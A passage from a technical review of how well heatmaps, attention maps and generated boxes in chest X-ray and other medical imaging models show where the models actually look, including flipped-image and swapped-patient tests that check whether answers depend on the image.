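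The heatmaps did worst on small and complicated findings. For lung lesions, such as nodules, their IoU was 76% below the radiologists'. Saporta and colleagues rescaled size so that the smallest example of a finding counted as 0 and the largest as 1, and going from 0 to 1 was associated with a 0.57 rise in IoU. IoU was lower for long or irregular shapes. Some of the size effect is arithmetic, because an imprecise hot area overlaps a large region more easily than a small one. But the radiologists' outlines are subject to the same arithmetic, and the heatmaps still fell further behind them as findings got smaller. Visual inspection suggested that the heatmaps also did poorly because they tended to spill over anatomical boundaries and often showed one large blob where a patient had several separate abnormalities. These Grad-CAM maps were generated from a grid of only 14×14 cells.

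The classifier could detect a finding accurately and still produce a poor heatmap. For support devices (pacemakers, tubes and catheters), its AUC was 0.969. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the hottest point of the heatmap was on a device in only 35.5% of cases. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor overlap score can mean either that the classifier used something other than the device, such as a confounder elsewhere in the image, or that it used the device but Grad-CAM failed to show it. Overlap scores can't distinguish these causes, so a hospital that relied on them might reject a sound classifier because of a bad heatmap.

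### Seven matching models

Luo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind for vision-language models, with 12,601 cases and 36 findings from seven collections of chest radiographs. All seven of their models are matching models. CLIP learned from general images and captions and BiomedCLIP from scientific figures, while the other five trained on chest radiographs. None had any training on the marked regions. These are the percentages of hits in the pointing game, averaged over findings where a collection has more than one:

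| Model | Pneumonia (RSNA) | Pneumothorax (SIIM-ACR) | COVID-19 | CheXDet-10 | CheXlocalize | ChestX-ray14 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.4 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | 12.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| MedKLIP | 42.8 | 1.6 | 28.1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 40.1 | 23.7 |
| MAVL | 29.3 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 15.9 |
| KAD | 70.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 32.2 | 24.2 | 43.6 | 18.4 |
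| DeViDe | 70.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 49.2 | 21.5 |
| CARZero | 83.7 | 5.6 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 33.4 | 61.6 | 39.1 |

CARZero had the highest score in every column. The hottest point on its heatmap was inside the marked region in 83.7% of pneumonia cases, but only in 39.1% on VinDr-CXR, a collection with 21 findings, and in 5.6% of the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax cases.

Luo and colleagues don't report chance levels or comparisons with shifted boxes or other patients' marks, but their best-threshold scores allow a rough estimate of chance. For pneumonia, CLIP and BiomedCLIP both have a Dice of 20.20% and an IoU of 11.97%. Two models trained so differently would be unlikely to match to the second decimal on both scores unless the best threshold for both was zero, which makes the whole image hot. In that case, the IoU is the share of the image that the radiologists' boxes cover, and a random point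 would hit a pneumonia box about 12% of the time. CLIP would then be below chance, BiomedCLIP at about chance, and CARZero at seven times chance.

CLIP and BiomedCLIP again have the same IoU for pneumothorax, which by the same reasoning puts the chance level at about 1.6%. CARZero's IoU of 5.6% is more than three times that, so its map contains some information about where the pneumothorax is, but far too little to be clinically useful.

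The type of mark radiologists made probably affects the score too. CARZero's 5.6% comes from a collection with pixel-level outlines of the escaped air, which is often a thin crescent. On ChestX-ray14, where radiologists drew boxes, it scored 42.9% for pneumothorax. A box around a crescent also contains much ordinary lung, so it is much easier to hit. The patients also differed, so the marks may not explain the whole gap. On CheXlocalize, which also has outlines, CARZero scored 18.2%. That equals 2 hits in 11, and Saporta and colleagues had 11 test cases of pneumothorax. Their radiologists hit more than 90% of them.

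Some of the other scores are based on few patients. Every COVID-19 score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that there were only 32 cases. On VinDr-CXR, six models scored 0% for clavicle fractures and CARZero scored 100%, so there may have been just one such fracture, yet clavicle fractures count as much in the average as enlarged hearts. Without clavicle fractures, CARZero's average would fall from 39.1% to about 36%.

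Enlarged hearts were among the easiest findings. CARZero scored 99.3% for them on ChestX-ray14, 86.6% on CheXlocalize and 76.3% on VinDr-CXR. A heatmap that marked the same spot on every film might score nearly as well, and without that comparison it is hard to know how much of the 99.3% is due to the model. Nodules and masses are a better test because their position varies, and CARZero scored 37.6% for them on VinDr-CXR.

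Searching for a threshold instead of fixing it at 0.5 raised Dice by 11.8 percentage points for DeViDe, 9.7 for KAD, 5.9 for CARZero and 0.4 for BiomedCLIP. Luo and colleagues interpret the large gains as a sign of poor calibration, meaning that the heatmap ranks areas reasonably well but 0.5 is the wrong cutoff. They recommend reporting Dice at both the fixed and searched thresholds.

*XBENCH* includes no generating models, but *CheXthought* (2026) has a small related result for models that write out their reasoning about a radiograph. It compares Grad-CAM maps on 300 radiographs with records of where radiologists directed their attention. The mean residual correlation was 0.083, close to zero. A second version of the model had trained on the radiologists' attention coordinates, which ought to have made its maps match their attention more closely, but its correlation was −0.004.

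### What the correlation with accuracy supports

Luo and colleagues found that models that recognised findings better also scored better in the pointing game, which is encouraging for defenders of heatmaps. The relationship was very tight, with an R² of 0.92, meaning that a straight-line fit accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. This might suggest that if a model is accurate, its heatmaps are probably right too.

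The correlation is evidence that the heatmaps are related to what the models have learned. If they weren't, there would be no reason to expect the two rankings to agree. A developer choosing between CLIP and CARZero could reasonably treat the pointing scores as one more sign that CARZero is better.

Even if models that recognise more findings also produce more accurate heatmaps, a doctor can't infer from this that a heatmap supports a model's answer for a particular patient. Suppose model A recognises 90% of findings and its heatmaps hit the marked region in 80% of cases, while the figures for model B are 60% and 30%. Model A is better on both measures. Now suppose that A's heatmaps hit the region in 80% of the cases it gets right and also in 80% of the cases it gets wrong. Of 1,000 patients with the finding, A is right about 900, with 720 hits, and wrong about 100, with 80 hits. Among the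 800 patients with a hit, A is right about 720, or 90%, which is the same as its rate for all 1,000 patients, so a hit doesn't make its answer more likely to be correct.

The R² of 0.92 is compatible with that situation because it relates averages for whole models. To learn whether a heatmap is informative about a single answer, researchers would have to compare cases within one model. Saporta and colleagues did something close to this with their classifiers. Across 2,365 combinations of image and finding, the rank correlation between the classifier's confidence and the IoU of its map was 0.285, which gives a square of about 0.08, compared with 0.92 across models. Even 0.285 may overstate the relationship, because they blanked the map whenever the classifier's probability was low, so low confidence automatically produced low overlap. When they scored localisation as hit or miss instead of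 by IoU, it correlated positively with confidence for four of the ten findings.

Luo and colleagues also found that the relationship no longer held when they looked at individual findings. On VinDr-CXR, the models recognised pneumothorax, calcification and nodules well but located them poorly. This may be because a model can detect such findings from cues spread over the whole image.

The choice of heatmaps may also partly explain why the correlation is so tight. CLIP and BiomedCLIP, the two models with the weakest recognition, have no cross-attention between the text and the image patches, so their maps must come from similarity. Zhao and colleagues found that similarity in CLIP often favours the background. The top three models, KAD, DeViDe and CARZero, all use cross-attention. Part of the rise in pointing scores could therefore come from a better kind of map rather than from better recognition,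 and the two effects are hard to separate with only seven models.

The pointing game requires a marked region, so it covers only patients who have the finding and leaves out false alarms. When a model reports pneumonia in healthy lungs, there is no marked region to hit, but the heatmap still has a hottest point, which may well lie in a lung. A high pointing score therefore doesn't show whether the heatmap would help a doctor recognize a false alarm.

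### Three-dimensional scans

On CT and MRI scans, a heatmap has to highlight the right slice as well as the right place within it. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared two image classifiers on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a 3D ResNet, a three-dimensional convolutional network, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The other was their own design, which encodes each slice separately and then combines the slices with a transformer. Its heatmap combines attention weights over the slices with attention weights over the patches within each slice.

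A radiologist with five years of experience reviewed 50 randomly chosen maps from each classifier for each type of scan, without knowing which classifier had produced them. He judged whether each map highlighted a slice that contained the lesion and whether it accurately pointed to the lesion's core.

| Scan | 3D ResNet, right slice | 3D ResNet, lesion core | Slice transformer, right slice | Slice transformer, lesion core |
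|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The ResNet was accurate on two of the three tasks, with an AUC of 0.91 for breast cancer and 0.92 for telling malignant from benign lung nodules. The slice transformer's AUCs were only 0.03 higher, at 0.94 and 0.95, but about half of its heatmaps pointed to the lesion, while none of the ResNet's did. The ResNet's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether its heatmaps marked the right place.

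The study doesn't show whether the ResNet failed to use the lesions or Grad-CAM failed to show that it had used them, because the two classifiers differ in both architecture and heatmap method. Müller-Franzes and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They had one radiologist and no outlines precise enough for IoU. They also report no chance level for whether a map highlights the right slice, though a map spread over many slices will include the right one fairly often. Chance is less of a concern when judging whether the map highlights the lesion's core. In the knee scans, the slice transformer's map highlighted a slice with the torn meniscus in 47 of 50 scans but pointed to the tear in only 3.

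## Whether anatomical terms lead to the right structure

Liu and colleagues distinguish semantic grounding, which is knowledge of what to look for, from visual grounding, which is the ability to find it in the image. A model can fail at either. Answering "What diseases are included in the picture?" requires knowledge of how each disease looks, while answering "Is the kidney enlarged?" mostly requires finding the kidney. Overlap scores for consolidation or atelectasis mix the two abilities, because those words mean nothing without medical training. Organ names require much less knowledge, so they give a cleaner test of whether a model can match a word to a place in the image.

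### Questions about organs and lesions

Liu and colleagues built the VGMED dataset to test visual grounding separately. They collected 13,962 images from 44 public collections that already contained outlines of organs or lesions, and replaced each outline with a bounding box. They then added about 28,000 questions on the boxed structures. Half are localisation questions from ten fixed templates, such as "Is there a {label} in the image?" GPT-4 wrote the other half about visible attributes such as size or shape, and was instructed to avoid diagnosis, treatment and position.

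Three doctors, from general practice, neurology and radiology, helped write the instructions. Clinicians then rated each question from 1 to 5 on clinical relevance, dependence on the boxed region and how little medical knowledge it required. Liu and colleagues discarded every sample with a rating below 3. On each scale, more than 83% of the remaining questions had the top rating.

The dataset provides limited evidence about chest radiographs. Only three of the 44 collections include X-rays, and two of those three are pneumothorax collections, so most of the evidence comes from CT, MRI and other scans. Also, the label in each localisation question comes from a box on the same image, so the correct answer is always yes, and a model could get every question right without finding anything.

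### Three measures of alignment

Liu and colleagues computed last-token attention maps, divided them by the map for a generic prompt, and compared them with the boxes in three ways. The attention ratio is the share of heat inside the box divided by the share of the image that the box covers. With h_i for the heat in cell i, R for the box and n for the number of cells,

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} h_i \,/\, \sum_i h_i}{|R|/n}$$

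A uniform map has a ratio of 1. The ratio takes no account of how the heat is spread within the box, so Liu and colleagues added two measures that do. Both treat the box and the map as probability distributions. Let m_i be 1/|R| inside the box and 0 outside, and let a_i be the heat in cell i divided by the total heat. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m \,\|\, a) = \sum_{i \in R} m_i \log\frac{m_i}{a_i}$$

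It is 0 when all the heat lies evenly inside the box, and it grows without limit as any cell in the box approaches zero heat. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average r, which keeps the result between 0 and log 2, or about 0.69:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m \,\|\, r) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a \,\|\, r), \qquad r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_i + a_i)$$

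Here are the three measures for some invented maps, using a box of 30 cells on a 16×16 grid.

| Invented map | Attention ratio | KL divergence | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat in the box, spread evenly | 8.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of heat in the box, spread evenly | 1.71 | 1.61 | 0.42 |
| 20% in the box, nine tenths of it in 10 of the 30 cells | 1.71 | 2.54 | 0.48 |
| Heat spread evenly over the whole image | 1.00 | 2.14 | 0.51 |

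The third map scores worse on KL divergence than a map with no information, although it has 1.7 times as much heat in the box as chance would give. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that their questions require attention to the whole box. That is doubtful for some questions, because the edges of the heart may be enough to judge its size, and a model that focused on them would get a poor KL score. The corners of a box around a slanting organ also contain other tissue, and a map that correctly avoided them would lose points too.

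### Medical images and everyday photographs

The eight medical models in the study were LLaVA-Med, LLaVA-Tri, MedRegA, two sizes of VILA-M3 and three versions of HuatuoGPT-Vision. For comparison, Liu and colleagues drew the same number of samples from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around objects, and generated questions the same way.

All eight models had lower attention ratios and higher divergences on the medical images than on the photographs. The gap appeared in most layers and for both types of question. Liu and colleagues plot these results by layer without a table of values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

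The same medical models aligned well with objects in photographs, so model weakness does not obviously explain their poor alignment on medical images. The general-purpose model LLaVA-v1.5 also did well on photographs but poorly on medical images, and the newer general models InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL did poorly on medical images too. Better medical training of the image network may not be enough to fix the problem, because one version of HuatuoGPT-Vision used the image network from BiomedCLIP and still had it.

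Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to medical images. Their comparison with photographs supports this, with some reservations. The main object in a photograph is often large, distinct from its background and the reason someone took the picture, so it may draw the model's attention whatever the question. Dividing the attention map by the map for a generic prompt removes only part of this effect. The photographs were also sampled at random and not matched to the medical images by box size, which matters because a uniform map has a higher KL divergence for a small box than for a large one. But box size alone would not easily explain the results, because a small box also leaves more room for a high attention ratio, and the medical images had lower ratios. Whether attention is a valid measure of grounding is a separate question.

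### Masking the patches with little attention

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the answers by changing the attention. Their method, VGRefine, needs no further training and has two steps.

The first step, attention triage, produces a mask. Liu and colleagues ranked all the model's attention heads by how well their maps matched the boxes on everyday photographs, and kept the best 20. For each new medical image, VGRefine averages the maps from these heads and discards the half of the patches with the least attention. They used photographs for the ranking to keep medical test data from leaking into the method. This worked because the heads that aligned best on photographs were often also the best on medical images.

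The second step, attention knockout, applies the mask only at layer 16. It sets the attention weights between the question's tokens and the discarded patches to zero, so no information passes directly from those patches to the question's tokens at that layer.

The table gives the percentage of questions that the 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-Vision answered correctly. The first four tests use only the closed questions from collections of questions about medical images.

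| Test | Original model | With VGRefine |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| SLAKE | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| PathVQA | 60.7 | 67.6 |
| PMC-VQA | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Weighted average of these four | 65.3 | 68.4 |
| OmniMedVQA, eight types of image | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| OmniMedVQA, X-rays only | 74.2 | 80.2 |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 45.8 | 47.2 |

The 34-billion-parameter version improved by a similar amount, from 67.0% to 70.7% on the first four tests. The smaller model did not improve on ultrasound or dermoscopy (magnified images of skin).

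Liu and colleagues argue that because VGRefine adds no medical knowledge, its consistent gains must mean that poor visual grounding had been holding the model back. The gains are evidence that the model's use of image patches can be improved, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from looking in the right place. Discarding 30% of the patches worked almost as well as discarding 90%. PathVQA accuracy was 67.6% and 68.1% respectively, and the other three tests changed by half a point or less. If the gains came from restricting the model to the correct organ, the number of patches kept should matter more, unless most of the useful information was in the top tenth of patches anyway.

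PathVQA also accounts for much of the average gain, and two rival methods improved on the original model nearly as much there. AdaptVis, which adjusts attention in a different way, reached 67.6%, and ViCrop, which uses attention to enlarge part of the image, reached 66.7%. The original model may simply have been easy to improve on that test. A good control would discard a random half of the patches, or the half with the most attention, but Liu and colleagues report neither. The choice of heads did make some difference, because the gains on SLAKE and PMC-VQA disappeared with only the best head.

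### Boxes as answers

Some models can answer a question about location by giving the coordinates of a box. Researchers can then check whether the box is in the right place without choosing a layer, a head or a threshold, as they would for a heatmap.

Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), in *RadVLM*, trained a chest X-ray model to locate anatomical regions by name. When asked for the left apical zone (the top of the left lung), RadVLM might reply that it is at [0.57, 0.14, 0.85, 0.3]. These numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, as fractions of the image. RadVLM has no separate detector and generates the numbers as text, one token at a time, as it does words. The box is on the right of the image because radiographs are usually displayed with the patient's left on that side.

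Deperrois and colleagues trained RadVLM to locate anatomy using 80,000 examples from Chest ImaGenome, which gives boxes for 29 regions on MIMIC-CXR radiographs. They tested it on 2,000 others. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the reference box was at least 0.5. The score was mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of true regions it finds.

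| Model | Anatomical regions | Abnormalities | Phrases from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 85.3% | 35.7% | 82.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.8% | 11.3% | 80.1% |
| CheXagent | 6.2% | 26.0% | 69.7% |

Deperrois and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison on anatomy favours their model, RadVLM, because MAIRA-2 (a report-writing model) and CheXagent were not trained on that task. It is more informative to compare RadVLM's own results across tasks. The model was far more reliable at finding regions that every patient has than at finding abnormalities, which can be almost anywhere.

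One explanation is that normal anatomy is easier to recognise. Another is that its position is easier to guess. A model could do well by learning only where each region usually is and marking the same place on every film. An ordinary test set can't distinguish between these explanations, because recognising a structure and guessing its usual position lead to the same box.

### Mirrored radiographs

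Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert (2026), in *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, flipped radiographs from left to right to tell whether a model recognises a structure or relies on its usual position. On a flipped film, the heart points to the other side and the left lung appears on the left of the picture. A model that recognises the left lung should move its box, while one that relies on the usual position should leave the box where it was.

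RadVLM's scores on the flipped films were very low, with an average IoU of 0.108 and an mAP of 0.08. The breakdown by structure suggests why:

| Structure | RadVLM's IoU on flipped images | AnatomiX's IoU on flipped images |
|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Right lung | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Left clavicle (collarbone) | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Right clavicle | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Aortic arch | 0.05 | 0.73 |
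| Heart | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Vertebral column | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Abdominal cavity | 0.81 | 0.84 |

When the images are flipped, RadVLM's IoU averages about 0.003 for the 25 structures with "left" or "right" in their names. Randomly placed boxes would overlap the correct region more often. The low score suggests that RadVLM kept drawing each box in its usual position, which is on the wrong side of a flipped image. Several structures near the middle of the chest kept high scores because flipping the image hardly moves them.

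The 85.3% and the 0.08 are compatible because Deperrois and colleagues measured whether the boxes are in the right place on ordinary films, while Hashmi and colleagues measured whether they follow the anatomy when the film is flipped. A smaller gap remains on unflipped films, where Hashmi and colleagues gave RadVLM an mAP of only 0.49. They asked about 36 structures instead of 29, and their mAP seems stricter, since AnatomiX scored only 0.81 for the left lung even though its left-lung boxes had an average IoU of 0.88. But MAIRA-2 scored slightly higher in their test than in the one by Deperrois and colleagues, so strictness can't fully explain the gap.

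Hashmi and colleagues also list "upper" and "lower" among the distinctions that RadVLM gets wrong. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they flipped the images only from side to side. A box for the left upper lung zone scores zero if it is on the wrong side of the chest, even if it is at the correct height.

AnatomiX, their own model, works in two stages. A detector trained on more than 237,000 radiographs first finds the 36 structures, using one learned vector for each. A language model then receives the image patches, the detector's boxes, its vector for each structure and a short sentence about each structure retrieved from a database. AnatomiX had an average IoU of 0.712 on flipped films, compared with 0.73 on ordinary ones. Hashmi and colleagues describe this as no loss of performance. The average did fall only slightly, but the IoU for the right clavicle fell from 0.75 to 0.38.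 The two clavicles look almost the same, so the model can only tell which is which by using the rest of the chest.

A model could also pass the flipping test by reading the side marker, the letter L or R that the radiographer places on the film. Hashmi and colleagues erased the markers by hand on some of the flipped images, and AnatomiX still located structures on the correct side. They give example pictures and no scores, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show how often AnatomiX succeeds without markers.

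Without the marker, the question may not have a definite answer. A few people have situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored, and their ordinary radiographs look very much like flipped radiographs of other people. By relying on position, RadVLM would put the left lung on the correct side for such a patient, while a model that inferred the side from the heart would probably get it wrong. RadVLM's failure on flipped films shows that it relies on position, but not that doing so is always wrong.

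### Changing "left" to "right" in the question

A complementary test changes one word of the question and keeps the image the same. A researcher computes a heatmap for "Is there an opacity in the left lung?", then another with "left" changed to "right". If the two heatmaps are the same, they can't be evidence that the model based its answer on the lung named in the question.

Let s(q) be the heat in the patient's left lung as a fraction of the heat in both lungs, when the question is q. The effect of the word is then

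$$\Delta = s(\text{left}) - s(\text{right})$$

Δ is 1 if all the heat moves from one lung to the other and 0 if nothing changes. If, for example, 55% of the lung heat is on the left for the first question and 52% for the second, Δ is 0.03. Even that difference might be due to chance, because any change in wording can alter attention slightly. The researcher should also measure how far the map moves when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, for example between "Is there" and "Do you see". Some methods, such as attention rollout on CLIP, would fail automatically because they don't use the text, so their Δ is always 0.

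Ordinary anatomical tests for boxes already include something close to this. Chest ImaGenome has many structures that come in left and right pairs, and a model that ignored the side named in the question would draw the wrong box for about half of those structures. RadVLM's score of 85.3% implies that its boxes usually follow the side named, yet it failed on flipped films. A test has to change the word and the image separately to show which one the box follows, as in this comparison of three invented models.

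| Image and question | Model that ignores the word | Model that links the word to a side of the picture | Model that recognises the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film, "left lung" | Box on the right of the picture | Right | Right |
| Ordinary film, "right lung" | Right | Left | Left |
| Flipped film, "left lung" | Right | Right | Left |
| Flipped film, "right lung" | Right | Left | Right |

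RadVLM fits the middle column and AnatomiX, for most structures, the last one.

Evidence of this kind is harder to find for heatmaps. Liu and colleagues did not compare maps for paired left and right questions, and they instructed GPT-4 to keep position out of the attribute questions. Hashmi and colleagues cite *Your other left!*, a 2025 conference paper by Wolf and colleagues, for the wider claim that vision-language models have trouble with relative positions in medical images. Until someone measures Δ for a particular model and heatmap method, a heatmap that highlights the left lung for a question about the left lung could be one that highlights it for every question.

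### Training that steers attention

If attention doesn't follow the anatomy, developers can try to push it there. Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, did this in a small report generator based on GPT-2, an early language model. Separate networks outline the lungs and the heart on each radiograph, and the program merges the outlines into one mask on a 32×32 grid. It then makes 12 blurred copies, one for each layer of GPT-2, with the most blur at the first layer and the least at the last. At layer ℓ it adds the mask M to the attention scores before they become weights:

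$$A'_{\ell} = A_{\ell} + M_{\ell}$$

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the mask is 1 inside the lungs and heart and 0 elsewhere, covers 40% of the image, and the model has no preference of its own. Adding 1 to a score multiplies its weight, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, by e, or about 2.72. The share of attention inside the mask becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 2.72}{0.4 \times 2.72 + 0.6} \approx 0.64$$

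Almost two thirds of the heat would fall on the lungs and heart before the model had learned anything about either. The heatmap would look anatomically sensible, but much of its pattern would come from the mask.

The mask improved the reports, raising the mean F1 score from 0.083 to 0.238 across five important findings and from 0.170 to 0.316 across all 14. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues interpret this as improved spatial grounding. A simpler interpretation is that the lungs and heart contain most of the useful information, and a small model benefits from being directed towards them. The mask is also the same for every word of the report, so it doesn't direct the model to the heart for the word "heart" or to the base of the lung for "effusion".

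If training or a mask has forced a heatmap onto the lungs, the map is no longer independent evidence that the model relies on them. It may still reveal things that the training or mask did not determine. This mask treats the two lungs alike, for example, so a difference in heat between them would have to come from elsewhere in the model. To test whether the model relies on the lungs, a researcher could subtract the mask from the scores and redraw the map, or hide part of a lung and see whether the report changes.

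The same problem affects clinicians' judgments of VGRefine. Five clinicians compared attention maps from before and after the method on 20 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged the VGRefine map more reasonable and trustworthy in 76% of cases and commented that it had less noise. But VGRefine suppresses patches that receive little attention, so its maps would be expected to look cleaner whether or not the answer had a better basis.

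Bose and colleagues steered VALOR less directly during training, so its heatmaps are more useful as evidence. For each radiograph, the model writes several candidate reports. A second model, which stays fixed, turns the radiograph and each report into vectors and ranks the reports by their similarity to the image. The most similar report gets 1 point and the least similar gets 0, and the reward also includes a score for agreement with the radiologist's report. Attention weights play no part in the reward, so any increase in VALOR's focus on the diseased lung was not directly rewarded, and its focus could have decreased instead. However, the only examples of such an increase are the two radiographs discussed earlier. The reports also improved only modestly on a second collection, IU-Xray, where the image-based stage raised F1 from 55.8 to 57.2 out of 100.

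### Whether the box belongs to the sentence

A model like RadVLM writes a box's coordinates as text, so a correctly placed box next to a correct sentence doesn't show that the model based the sentence on that region. If the model writes "the heart is enlarged" before the coordinates, the words can't depend on the coordinates. In one training conversation, the assistant mentions an enlarged heart in its first answer and gives the box only when the user asks where it is. The box could be accurate even if the model had called the heart enlarged only because the phrase is common in its training data, since every patient has a heart to locate.

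In the phrase test, Deperrois and colleagues gave RadVLM a phrase from an existing report and asked for its location. RadVLM's score of 82.8% shows that it can usually find the area a correct phrase describes, which is useful to a doctor who wants to check the phrase. But the score doesn't show that the phrases RadVLM writes itself came from the areas it would mark for them.

Two simple experiments would help. One is to ask the model to locate a finding that the patient does not have, and record how often it draws a box anyway. The other is to hide the area inside the box and generate the sentence again. If the sentence stays the same for most images, the model was not relying on the area inside the box to write it.

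In AnatomiX the connection is closer by design, because the model uses the detector's vector for each structure both to find its box and to retrieve the sentence about it. Hashmi and colleagues tested versions of the model with some inputs removed. With the image patches alone, the average IoU for anatomical structures was 0.04, and adding the detector's boxes raised it to 0.46, so the language model depends heavily on the detector when it states a location. In the model's reports, F1 for clinical findings fell from 0.24 with the image patches alone to 0.21 with the boxes added, but rose to 0.30 when the retrieved sentences were added instead.

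## Whether the answer depends on the image

Software can draw a heatmap that highlights part of a radiograph even if the model gives the same answer to every radiograph. To check for this, researchers have to change the image, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran this experiment on eight systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Five are vision-language models that generate text. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical. Two more, DeepSeek-R1-7B and MedGemma-27B, are text-only controls that receive the question without the image, although MedGemma-27B can take images. The last is an image-only reference that never sees the question's wording. A network called RAD-DINO turns the radiograph into a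 vector, and a simple classifier for each finding turns the vector into yes or no.

The systems answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a named finding is present, for example "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" For 452 of them, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the correct answer is always yes. The other 1,400 have no boxes, and the correct answer is yes for 650 and no for 750. The remaining 696 questions quote a sentence from a report and ask whether it describes the radiograph accurately. The sentence contains a deliberate error in 576 of these.

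### Another patient's radiograph

The main test replaces the radiograph with another patient's. In a same-label swap, both radiographs have the same label for the finding in question; for example, both show a pneumothorax. In an opposite-label swap, the labels differ; for example, the original shows a pneumothorax and the replacement doesn't. A perfect model would keep all its answers after a same-label swap and change them all after an opposite-label swap.

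Lotfinia and colleagues count only answers that were correct on the original film. If K is the percentage kept after a same-label swap and C the percentage changed after an opposite-label swap, their summary score is

$$C - (100 - K)$$

100 − K is the percentage of answers that change when the label stays the same. Subtracting it removes the changes caused only by showing a different image. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that ignores the image scores 0. A model that guesses at random between two answers changes half of them after either swap, so it also scores about 0.

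| System | Kept, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only reference | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both text-only controls | 100 | 0 | 0 |

(Gemma's score differs slightly from the formula because it sometimes declined to answer after a swap.)

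LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question except 35, for which it gave no usable answer. Its probability of "yes", which can show smaller effects of the image than a yes-or-no answer, also hardly separated films with a finding from films without it, with an AUC of 0.527. Lotfinia and colleagues used a converted version of the model and didn't compare it with the original software, so the original might behave differently. For the version they ran, a doctor couldn't learn why the model said yes from a heatmap, even one with a perfect overlap score.

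The top four systems in the table use the image, but they kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label. If a hospital's software loaded the wrong patient's film, and that patient had the opposite label for the finding, MedGemma-1.5-4B would repeat the first patient's answer nearly half the time, averaged over these questions. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the new film had the same label as when it had the opposite one, and it answered no to more than 90% of the finding questions.

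A film from another patient may differ in more than the finding. It may also show different devices or other diseases, or have a different projection, and any of these could affect the answer. Projection does not fully explain the results, because the image-only reference and the three vision-language models that use the image still scored between 16.1 and 33.5 on the 680 questions where both replacement films had the same projection as the original. All eight systems also behaved the same way on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital.

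### What a model can score without an image

MedGemma-27B, working from the text alone, answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly. LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral received the images and scored 47.9% and 46.6%. If the 251 questions that MedGemma-27B declined to answer count as wrong, its score falls to 49.8%, which is still higher than the other two models' scores. Answering no to every question would have scored 52.0%.

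The text-only model's score comes from the mix of questions. It answered yes to 92.6% of the finding questions, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 where yes is always correct, 4.5 points higher than Gemma on the questions both models answered. It scored only 46.4% on the 1,400 questions where the correct answer varies.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It averages the share of yes-questions answered correctly and the share of no-questions answered correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that require the image, Gemma scored 63.4%, Qwen 61.0%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4% and the text-only MedGemma 53.0%. All three models that use the image scored significantly higher than the text-only model, but MedGemma-1.5-4B led it by only 4.6 points.

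*MIRAGE* (2026) removed all the images from ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest radiographs, and trained a small, 3-billion-parameter language model on the public questions and answers. On the held-out questions, this model outperformed every frontier multimodal model tested. It also wrote explanations in the same style, describing images it had never received. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model needed the image. The larger models may still have used the radiographs, even though they made more mistakes.

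### Blank, scrambled and look-alike images

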